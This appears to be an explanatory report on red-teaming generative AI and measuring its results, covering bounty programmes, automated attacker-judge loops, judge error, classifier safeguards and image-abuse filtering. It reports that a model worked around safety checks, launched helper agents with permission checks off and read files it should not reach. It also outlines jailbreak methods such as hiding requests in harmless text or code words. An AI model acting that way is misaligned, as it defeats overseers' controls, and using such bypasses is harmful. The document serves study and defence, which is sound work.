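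OpenAI turns problems found by human testers into automated evaluations, so that it can check later versions without having people find the same problems again. It did this for DALL-E 3, where a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. Testers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave GPT-4 their prompts as examples and had it generate many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the rewriting model either refused each prohibited request or changed it enough to comply with the rules.

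Public contests and bounty programmes, which pay people for the failures they find, bring in more testers. Anthropic ran a bounty programme for its weapons classifiers with HackerOne, a company that organises such schemes. Participants had to find a single technique that got detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final version of the safeguards. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

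When a bounty programme finds nothing, that is weaker evidence than the hours spent on it suggest. In tests of an intermediate version, participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a technique that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find such techniques, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A developer that had relied on the bounty alone would have been overconfident in that version.

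### Automated and mixed testing

Automated red-teaming usually involves three models. An attacker model receives a goal, such as obtaining the bank email, and writes a prompt. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the response against the goal. The attacker then uses the response and the score to write a better prompt, and the cycle continues until the attacker succeeds or reaches a limit. Some versions develop several lines of attack at once and drop the weak ones. A mistake by the judge distorts the final results and also leads the attacker to revise its prompts based on a wrong score.

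An attacker model may keep producing variations of one successful trick. To prevent this, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search with a fixed number of queries and requires the search to cover different kinds of harm and attack. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI publishes for others to run, the method found failures at a higher rate and in more categories than manual testing did.

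Some developers now let an AI agent organise the whole process. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama 4 Scout in which a person stated the aims in ordinary language and the agent chose the methods, ran the attacks and wrote up the results. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals through 674 attacks, which took 7,727 trials and about three hours. Gradual escalation over a conversation needed an average of 9.4 trials per goal, compared with 25.4 for a method that explores several lines of attack and drops the less promising ones.

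The speed is impressive, but the reported attack success rate of 85 per cent (the share of adversarial attempts that produce the behaviour under test) is overstated. The agent recorded 401 full jailbreaks, or 59.5 per cent of the attacks, and 20 partial ones. The 85 per cent figure matches the study's total of 573 "findings", which must include 152 attacks listed as refusals in the same results. One model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool, and they did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. The study supports the claim that an agent can run a large test in an afternoon, but it does not show that the test was as good as one designed by experts.

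Automated red-teaming is also limited by the instructions it is given. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher, argues that an automated attacker can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but will not detect that a harm is missing from the list. To illustrate this, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to a small Llama model in English and got no unsafe answers. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. An automated classifier labelled the answers, and no speakers of the languages checked them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

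Microsoft had a better result with its Phi-3.5 models, whose English safety training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Far more text is available in those languages than in Yoruba or Swahili, which may explain the difference. Gaikwad's experiment also weakens part of Gaikwad's own argument, because machine translation and machine grading were enough to find the failures. The human contribution was the decision to test languages other than English, and the whole test ran on a laptop in about two hours.

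Mixed testing is meant to combine human ideas with the volume of automated testing. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added personas to an existing program that rewrites harmful requests to suit different topics and styles of attack. Each persona is a short description of an imaginary person whose background and motives shape the new wording. The team used up to 150 starting prompts and tested six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

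Without personas, the average attack success rate was 15.3 per cent. When the program invented expert red-teamers to suit each prompt, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent and the prompts became slightly more varied. A single fixed persona, a "historical revisionist", reached 25.7 per cent, but its prompts were more alike. Invented ordinary users raised the rate only to 16 per cent but produced the most varied prompts. A developer looking for unfamiliar problems may therefore prefer ordinary-user personas despite their lower success rate. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, judged the answers and was also one of the targets, which could have affected the results.

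The researchers then asked 11 professional AI testers to write their own personas. All of them found some of the resulting prompts surprising. Participants who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to pursue harmful topics, and one explained that writing "I" felt too close. Inventing a character may therefore help testers explore topics they would otherwise avoid. The study is small, and it records participants' opinions of the tool more than how many extra failures it helped them find. Several of the researchers work at Apple, and the lead author did the research during an internship there, but none of the six models was Apple's.

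For the bank email, it would make sense for a fraud investigator to write the scenarios, a program to produce thousands of variations, and people to check a sample of the judge's decisions. The investigator's time is the scarce resource, so it should go to scenarios the program could not have invented.

### Turning findings into fixes

A developer that confirms a serious finding can train the model further, add or retrain a classifier, limit what the product does, act against particular accounts or decide not to release the product. OpenAI combined several of these measures for Astra. It says further training raised the refusal rate in its cyber jailbreak tests from 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 91.5 per cent for Astra. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk, and it planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity features only to a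 small group of testers at first. It delayed parts of the release while it worked on these protections. It expected legitimate users to face more interruptions but did not estimate how many.

One round of training is seldom enough, because a fix can introduce new faults. Microsoft alternated red-teaming and repairs on its Phi-3 models over several rounds. Some problems can be fixed without changing the model. When Microsoft's team found that an outdated component in a video-processing service could let attackers reach internal systems, the component was updated and isolated from the network.

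Limiting the product is quick, but it affects many harmless users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training examples and retrained it. In testing, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the weaker model, so most of the requests caught by the original limit were ones Anthropic was willing to allow once it could identify them. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

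Cunningham and colleagues provide the most complete figures on the benefits and drawbacks of a text safeguard. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Testers defeated it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and 32 per cent with another, though an attacker might find a version that reduced the model's capability less.

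Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which assesses the output together with the prompt. This made code words easier to detect but required 50 per cent more computing. The company then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10 per cent of the total. In the final version, a probe does the screening. It is a simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces while generating text, so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

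| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A technique counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. The clearest gain is that the final system uses about a thirtieth of the computing power of the older one. On a service with ten million requests a day, it would refuse about 5,000, including any it was right to refuse.

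The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent in an earlier paper, but its rebuilt copy of the older system refused only 0.073 per cent, so the fairer comparison shows a reduction of about a third. The security evidence rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no better than the older one, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The classifiers also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

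According to Anthropic, government testers from the US and UK, private firms and internal teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers nevertheless found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

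Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. On that evidence, the jailbreak would get the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Anthropic made this assessment itself and had a strong interest in the conclusion. But the episode shows why developers and governments need to agree in advance on how to rate the severity of findings, since this one took a major product offline for 19 days.

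Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99 per cent figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic says its cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

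## What red-teaming results can and cannot show

Most red-team figures that developers publish are attack success rates. If testers ask a chat assistant for a fake bank email 200 times and get it 10 times, the rate is 5 per cent. That rate depends on the assistant, but also on how many tries the testers had, which prompts they chose, who judged the answers and what counted as harm.

### Why one model can get very different scores

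Many reports count goals instead of attempts. A goal, such as obtaining the bank email, counts as met if any one of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then over k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study which reported that a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an established one only 31 per cent. But the new attack had 392 tries at each prompt, and the established one had a single try. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

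Chouldechova's team at Microsoft also tested a Llama 2 model with plain requests and no special attack. They sent each request from another study's test set 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attacks in the other study had reportedly reached 88 per cent, although the two teams used different judges.

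Extra attempts don't always help an attacker as much as the single-attempt success rate suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections, attacks hidden in material that the model reads, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Some attacks must therefore have been much less likely to succeed than others, and a developer can't work out the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

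Red-teaming results also depend on the choice of prompts. The test set that Chouldechova and colleagues reused contains 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts are about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model gets a bad score for answering such requests, even though answering them is reasonable.

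Then someone has to judge the answers, and usually that is another model. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate throughout:

reported rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge catches 95 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless answers. If the true attack success rate is 2 per cent, the reported rate will be 6.8 per cent. If engineers then halve the true rate, the reported rate falls only to 5.9 per cent, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is.

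Automated judges can greatly misstate how many answers are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled, about 45 per cent of them as harmful. Going by the paper's error figures, a classifier built for the task would report 53 per cent as harmful, and three general chat models acting as judges would report 36, 8 and 3 per cent. Putting a polite refusal in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful answer made the chat models reverse between 39 and 88 per cent of their correct "harmful" verdicts. These were small models with untuned instructions, so the judges that large developers use are probably better.

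*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The title somewhat overstates the problem, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged. This excluded the many plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

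*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the single verdict with several simpler tasks for the judge. The method is designed to avoid false alarms, even if it misses some real jailbreaks. That suits researchers comparing attacks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer to catch more jailbreaks and accept more false alarms.

Even a judge that made no errors would need a definition of harm, and definitions differ between studies. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model was willing to help, even if its instructions would not work. Anthropic's weapons tests required an answer to contain enough of the right detail. If a model willingly gave bomb-making instructions that would not work, the attack would count as a success under the first definition but might not under the second.

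### When testers find no failures

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get the bank email and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 per cent, or roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If there are a million comparable uses a day, the test does not rule out as many as about 10,000 safeguard failures a day. The real number may be zero, but lowering the bound to one a day would take about three million attempts, all unsuccessful.

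Even that bound assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only 65 per cent of real failures, the bound rises to about 1.5 per cent. The attempts also have to be independent, and a developer may learn little more from 300 rewordings of the same trick than from a handful.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast the risk from many more prompts. The researchers estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones rise predictably as the number of prompts increases, so the researchers can extend the trend to a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the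 true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a forecast that rough is still more useful than knowing only that nothing went wrong. Underestimates are the more worrying errors, and they made up about a third of the forecasts of the single most dangerous prompt. The method also requires the test prompts and the later ones to come from the same source, but red-team prompts seldom resemble what users will send.

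### Why red-team prompts are not a sample of real use

Testers look for failures, so finding a phrasing that produces the bank email 20 per cent of the time does not show that the assistant fails on 20 per cent of all requests, or even of fraudulent ones. To estimate how many of these emails the phrasing will produce, the developer also needs to know how often people use it. If it appears in one of every 100,000 requests, a service that receives a million requests a day will receive it ten times and produce about two emails.

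Nobody knows that share before launch, and it will change over time. Once a working prompt appears on a forum, its use can rise from ten times a day to thousands. Fraudsters may also have more time than the testers, or know a trick the testers never thought of. An attack success rate will usually be far higher than the failure rate across all requests, but it may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

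Monitoring a product in use gives better evidence than red-teaming of how often problems occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that when the company's own staff used the model, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or started helper agents with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. A red team cannot provide such a rate from actual use, but the figure covers only what the monitoring caught and does not show how hostile customers would behave.

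### Findings, fixes and harm in the world

Readers of a red-team report should ask separately whether testing found failures, whether it covered the important ones, whether the fixes held on retest, and whether real-world harm fell.

Red-teaming provides its strongest evidence when it finds a failure. One saved conversation, if a competent person has checked it, is enough to prove that a model can write the bank email. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

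Evidence that a fix works usually covers only the attacks that testers repeated, as with the retrained classifier for Fable 5. It may also apply only to the product where the developer made the fix. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed child-safety weaknesses in Mythos 5 and said it had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai. It left the training fix for later models. Companies that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so a retest on claude.ai is weak evidence about those products.

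To find out whether harm has fallen, a developer would need information from outside its tests, such as fraud losses at banks or complaints from people whose photographs were misused. That information would be hard to interpret. Reports of fake bank emails might fall because the safeguard worked or because fraudsters moved to another model, and they might rise because the product gained users. Red-team reports generally don't include this information. A developer that says its product has become safer after red-teaming usually means that particular attacks work less often.

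Coverage is difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of harms to check a test against. A developer can say it tested 40 of the 50 risks on its own list, but not how many risks the list leaves out. But researchers have begun to study how testers decide what to look for.

### How instructions shape what testers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to hundreds of words, and some did not define what counted as harmful.

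In an experiment, the researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. They described each harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version used only the term "physical harm", the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making the poison ricin. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

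| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages hide some larger differences. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent for those aimed at a specific physical harm. The researchers think that naming something like ricin triggers well-trained refusals, while broader requests avoid them. A developer that tested only the notorious examples could therefore overestimate how safe its model is.

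The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, so the evidence for its effect is stronger than for the other features. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could explain their apparent effects. One AI model judged every answer, and no human testers took part. The researchers call a success rate "uninterpretable" without its instructions, which is a little strong given that most of the differences are only a few percentage points. The experiment also measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of harm each set of instructions caused testers to miss. Still, the main patterns held when the team repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, and rewriting instructions takes almost no effort.

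### What the makers of test sets say

Many automated tests start from a published collection of harmful prompts, so gaps in a collection can reappear in many evaluations. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with such collections. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. They worked in eight countries, and 15 were PhD students.

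People who reused a collection usually kept its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. One found that a popular set of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words. Another chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. That choice is defensible for one project, but if many others reuse the resulting set, impersonation gets little testing without anyone having explicitly decided that it should.

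Nineteen of the 22 studied only single requests and replies. Such tests would miss a fraudster who spends several messages establishing a story about staff training before asking for the bank email. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some said they needed such help to judge whether an answer was dangerous.

Only three participants came from industry, and the researchers excluded work on images and audio. The interviews therefore provide good evidence about public, text-based test sets but little about what large developers do privately. Anthropic, for example, tests Mythos 5.1 in longer conversations as well as with single requests.

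### The "security theater" critique

By early 2024, companies and governments were presenting red-teaming as a main answer to the risks of generative AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) assessed whether it deserved that role by examining six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and 104 research papers. They concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

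All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half of the reports included specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. The reports often left out details of the fixes, so readers could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Testers recruited from the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

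Releasing a model after testing does not mean the testing was just for show, since the fixes may have been good enough. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledged that companies might do more in private, and that red-teaming had found harms that more systematic methods missed. Their strongest point was that outsiders could not tell a serious exercise from a token one using the public record.

Developers had already conceded part of this. In comments to NIST, which the critique analyses, even companies with red-teaming experience asked for clearer definitions and guidance. OpenAI and others wanted tests of whole products as well as models. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed report can teach attackers what works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in defence of red-teaming that some of it is meant only to find examples of what can go wrong. That is reasonable, as long as the developer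 doesn't then use the results to claim that its model is safe.

Reporting has improved since then, at least at the largest companies. In February 2026 Anthropic broke down prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The results differed widely between settings, which a single average would have hidden. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

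The September system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside evaluators tested several versions of the model, and the company says their input contributes to its launch decisions. It arranges this outside testing under a framework it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, so the testing is not purely voluntary.

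Test results can now also delay a release, as OpenAI's results did with parts of Astra. The original criticism no longer applies to the biggest developers, although they still choose most of what they test and publish.

### Comparing developers and reporting results

A developer that reports an attack success rate of 2 per cent may not have a safer system than one that reports 8 per cent. It may have allowed one attempt instead of ten, or tested a finished product instead of a bare model. Even with the same prompts and the same judge, the comparison could be unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which automated judges often misclassified a safe response style of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

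Their conditions for a fair comparison are that both figures estimate the same thing and do so accurately. An outside tester who runs the same attacks on several models, as Gray Swan did, comes closer to meeting these conditions than developers who each design their own test. Even then, the resulting ranking applies only to those attacks.

A developer can at least publish enough for readers to see what its own figure means. Here is what that might look like for a hypothetical test of the bank email:

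| What to state | Bank email example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Final candidate for release, with prompt and output checks on |
| Access and instructions | Ordinary accounts; testers had a one-page brief with two sample scams |
| Hours | 160 hours, shared by two fraud investigators and three security testers |
| Attempts | 40 scenarios, 50 tries each; 30 tries succeeded, across four scenarios |
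| Grading rule | An email fails the test if a fraudster could send it unchanged; people rechecked 200 of the judge's verdicts |
| Unresolved findings | One scenario in Yoruba still works in 3 of 50 tries; retraining planned |

The attempts line alone gives two very different success rates, 1.5 per cent of tries and 10 per cent of scenarios. A developer that published only the 1.5 per cent figure would mislead readers, even though the figure is accurate.

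The recheck of the judge should include answers it passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody will know how many failures it missed. Gao also recommends trying to fool the judge. If publishing the full instructions would help attackers, the developer can instead describe their length, targets and examples, as Feffer and colleagues suggest.

CSET proposes running the same test on a version of the model without its safeguards. If the unprotected model writes the bank email in 90 per cent of tries and the protected one in 1.5 per cent, the safeguards are preventing most of the emails the model would otherwise write. If the unprotected model writes it in only 2 per cent of tries, the protected model's low score is little evidence that the safeguards work, and the developer should find out whether the prompts were too weak.

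## Stopping harmful images, video and audio from being generated

A red-team score for an image generator measures several safeguards at once. If testers fail to get a nude image of a colleague, the prompt check or the output check may have blocked it, or the model may never have learned to generate nudity. A developer that wants to know why its score is good, or how to improve a bad one, has to look at each safeguard separately.

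| Safeguard | What it examines | Result | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Images, clips or recordings and their captions | Keep or delete | The model combines harmless things it has learned |
| Prompt check | The words of the request | Allow, warn or refuse | Innocent wording hides the aim |
| Upload check | The user's photograph or recording, with the prompt | Allow or refuse | Consent is not visible in the file |
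| Output check | The finished image, clip or recording | Show or withhold | Unclear ages, brief moments in a video, cloned voices |
| Hash matching | A fingerprint of the file | Match or no match | New material is on no list |

### Filtering the training data

A training-data filter usually combines a list of known abuse material with a classifier that scores everything else. The developer deletes whatever matches the list or scores above a chosen threshold. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-generator company Runway, describes using hash matching, child-safety classifiers and checks by a language model.

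A low filtering threshold removes more abusive material, but it also removes medical pictures and family beach photographs. NIST cites research suggesting that large-scale filtering can make a model worse at generating unrelated images. Training only on licensed stock pictures and public-domain material avoids much of the problem, but it is expensive and may not provide enough data for a large model.

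The people who label examples for the classifier also make mistakes, some of them systematic. NIST points to a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. If labellers share that bias, a classifier trained on their judgements will be more likely to mistake abusive images of Black girls for pictures of adults.

Even if a filter removed all abuse imagery from the training data, an image model might still be able to generate it. During training, a model links the words in captions to shapes, textures and poses, and it can then combine these in ways that no training picture did. For example, it can draw a giraffe in a library without having seen one there. NIST calls this ability compositional generation, and it is much of what makes image models useful. It also means that a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and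 sexual images of adults may be able to combine the two.

Developers can try to stop a model from generating child sexual abuse imagery by removing pictures of children from its training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Redmiles and Troncoso, 2025) tested this defense, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery and counting how many queries an attacker needed to get that picture. When the filter missed even a small percentage of the pictures of children, the attacker needed only a few more queries than with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of images, reduced this difference and could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing children for legitimate users.

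That is good evidence against relying on the removal of children. It is less relevant to removing sexual images, since developers would not filter out glasses. Runway says it excludes sexual content involving adults as well as minors. OpenAI makes a weaker claim about adult material. It says it detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases, but in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, it says only that its classifiers help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content more generally. For a general image tool, removing adult nudity looks like the better choice, because few users would miss it, while a school would have little use for a tool that cannot draw children.

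### Checking prompts, photographs and voices

The most basic prompt check is a keyword list, which ignores context, so a list that includes "strip" will block a request for a comic strip. A classifier scores the whole sentence, and a language model can also consider what the user seems to want. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI runs a language-model check before any request reaches the image generator. Refusing a request at that point saves the computing power needed to generate the image, but the check can only assess what the user has written.

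OpenAI now also uses warnings to deter people who look for abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT interrupts such attempts, explains the consequences and points the user towards help. OpenAI then deletes the flagged conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Two years earlier, NIST had described warnings as a growing area of research and said that companies had tried them mainly in search engines, so there is likely to be little evidence on how well they work in a chatbot.

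An image editor has to check the photograph and the prompt together. A portrait of a colleague is harmless, and a request for beachwear may be too, but editing the portrait to put the colleague in a bikini without their consent is not. OpenAI says it analyses uploaded images together with prompts to look for malicious edits of this kind.

No such analysis can establish consent, because the photograph looks the same whether or not the colleague agreed. Consent can also be partial, as in NIST's example of someone who agrees to the creation of an AI image but not to its distribution. The developer therefore has to get evidence of consent from outside the file or refuse sexualised edits of real people altogether. For a general product, refusal is the sensible default and the easiest way to comply with the EU's ban on systems that generate NCII. It disappoints some consenting adults, but they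 lose much less than the colleague would if the image were made without consent.

Another advantage of a blanket rule is that the developer does not need to identify anyone. A list of politicians and celebrities to compare uploaded faces with would not include the colleague, and a database of everyone's faces would itself be a serious threat to privacy.

Before cloning a voice, a service can get some evidence of consent by asking the speaker to read out a newly chosen sentence and comparing that recording with the sample. A fraudster who has only a stolen voicemail will find this check harder to pass. But it shows only that the speaker took part, and they may not have agreed to every later use. A product that doesn't need to copy voices can offer a few preset ones and stop any output that drifts from them. That would deal with the fault testers found in GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated its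 user's voice.

### Checking the output

OpenAI uses the same "safety reasoning model" to check both the text and images that go into the generator and the picture that comes out. The model is trained to consider the intent behind a prompt as well as the company's rules.

Classifiers work best on clear nudity, according to NIST. They are less reliable when a picture is sexual or humiliating without being explicit, or when the person in it could be either 16 or 20. An AI-generated person has no real age to check, so the developer has to decide how young someone may look before the system blocks the image.

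Video needs many more checks than a still image, because a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 images. A developer that examines one frame per second needs only ten checks, but it may miss anything that appears for less than a second. The developer also has to check the sound. A transcript can reveal threats or sexual language but not whose voice is speaking, so a transcript check would pass a clip in which a company director's cloned voice asks an employee to ring back about a payment. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, notes that each prompt to a video model also gives testers more material to assess.

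Until recently, developers had little public evidence to help them choose a classifier for child abuse imagery. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms had relied on very few classifiers, all opaque, to find previously unidentified material. In November 2026 OpenAI made its own classifier free to vetted organisations and published a model card covering the classifier's training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). The classifier can indicate that an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators work out whether there is a real child to find.

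Newsroom America reports early results from three companies that tried the classifier. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are encouraging, but they measure different things. The first is the share of flags that were right, the second is a true positive rate, and the third depends on the company's rules for banning people. None is a false positive rate, which a developer would need to estimate how many harmless pictures the classifier will block.

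### Matching against known abuse material

Hash matching can tell a developer only whether a file, or something very like it, is already on a list of confirmed abuse material.

Software calculates a cryptographic hash from the exact data in a file, so identical files always have the same hash. Unrelated files can in principle share a hash, but a match is almost always right. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone can avoid a match with a trivial edit.

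A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. The software might shrink the image, discard the colour and fine detail, and record the remaining pattern of light and dark as a string of ones and zeros. A brighter or more compressed copy will have a similar string. The developer counts the positions where two strings differ and treats the pictures as a match if there are few differences. With strings of 256 digits, for example, it might accept up to 30. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that happen to look similar.

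Perceptual hashes also carry a privacy risk because AI models can reconstruct an approximate image from some types of hash, so a stolen database could expose victims again. NIST lists privacy-preserving versions as a subject for further research.

Small developers can use existing tools and services instead of building their own. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that use its models, recommends Meta's PDQ for matching images and YouTube's CSAI Match for videos. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplies lists of known child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, offers a simple matching service for eligible start-ups. For intimate images of adults, services such as StopNCII.org place most of the burden of identifying the pictures on victims.

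Generated images are almost always new, so hash matching is more useful for checking training data and uploads than for checking outputs. It also misses new abuse material that users post on large platforms. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom will require these platforms to look for material that nobody has hashed, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

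### Thresholds and overlapping failures

Suppose an image service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore misses 50 abusive requests and blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

Adding another check with the same rates should help, but how much depends on whether the two checks fail on the same requests:

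abusive requests missed = abusive requests × share the first check misses × share of those the second also misses

If the checks fail independently, the second misses 5 per cent of the 50 that get past the first, which leaves 2.5 on average. If the second instead misses half of those 50, 25 remain, ten times as many.

| Arrangement | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
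| One check (95% true positives, 1% false positives) | 50 | 9,990 |
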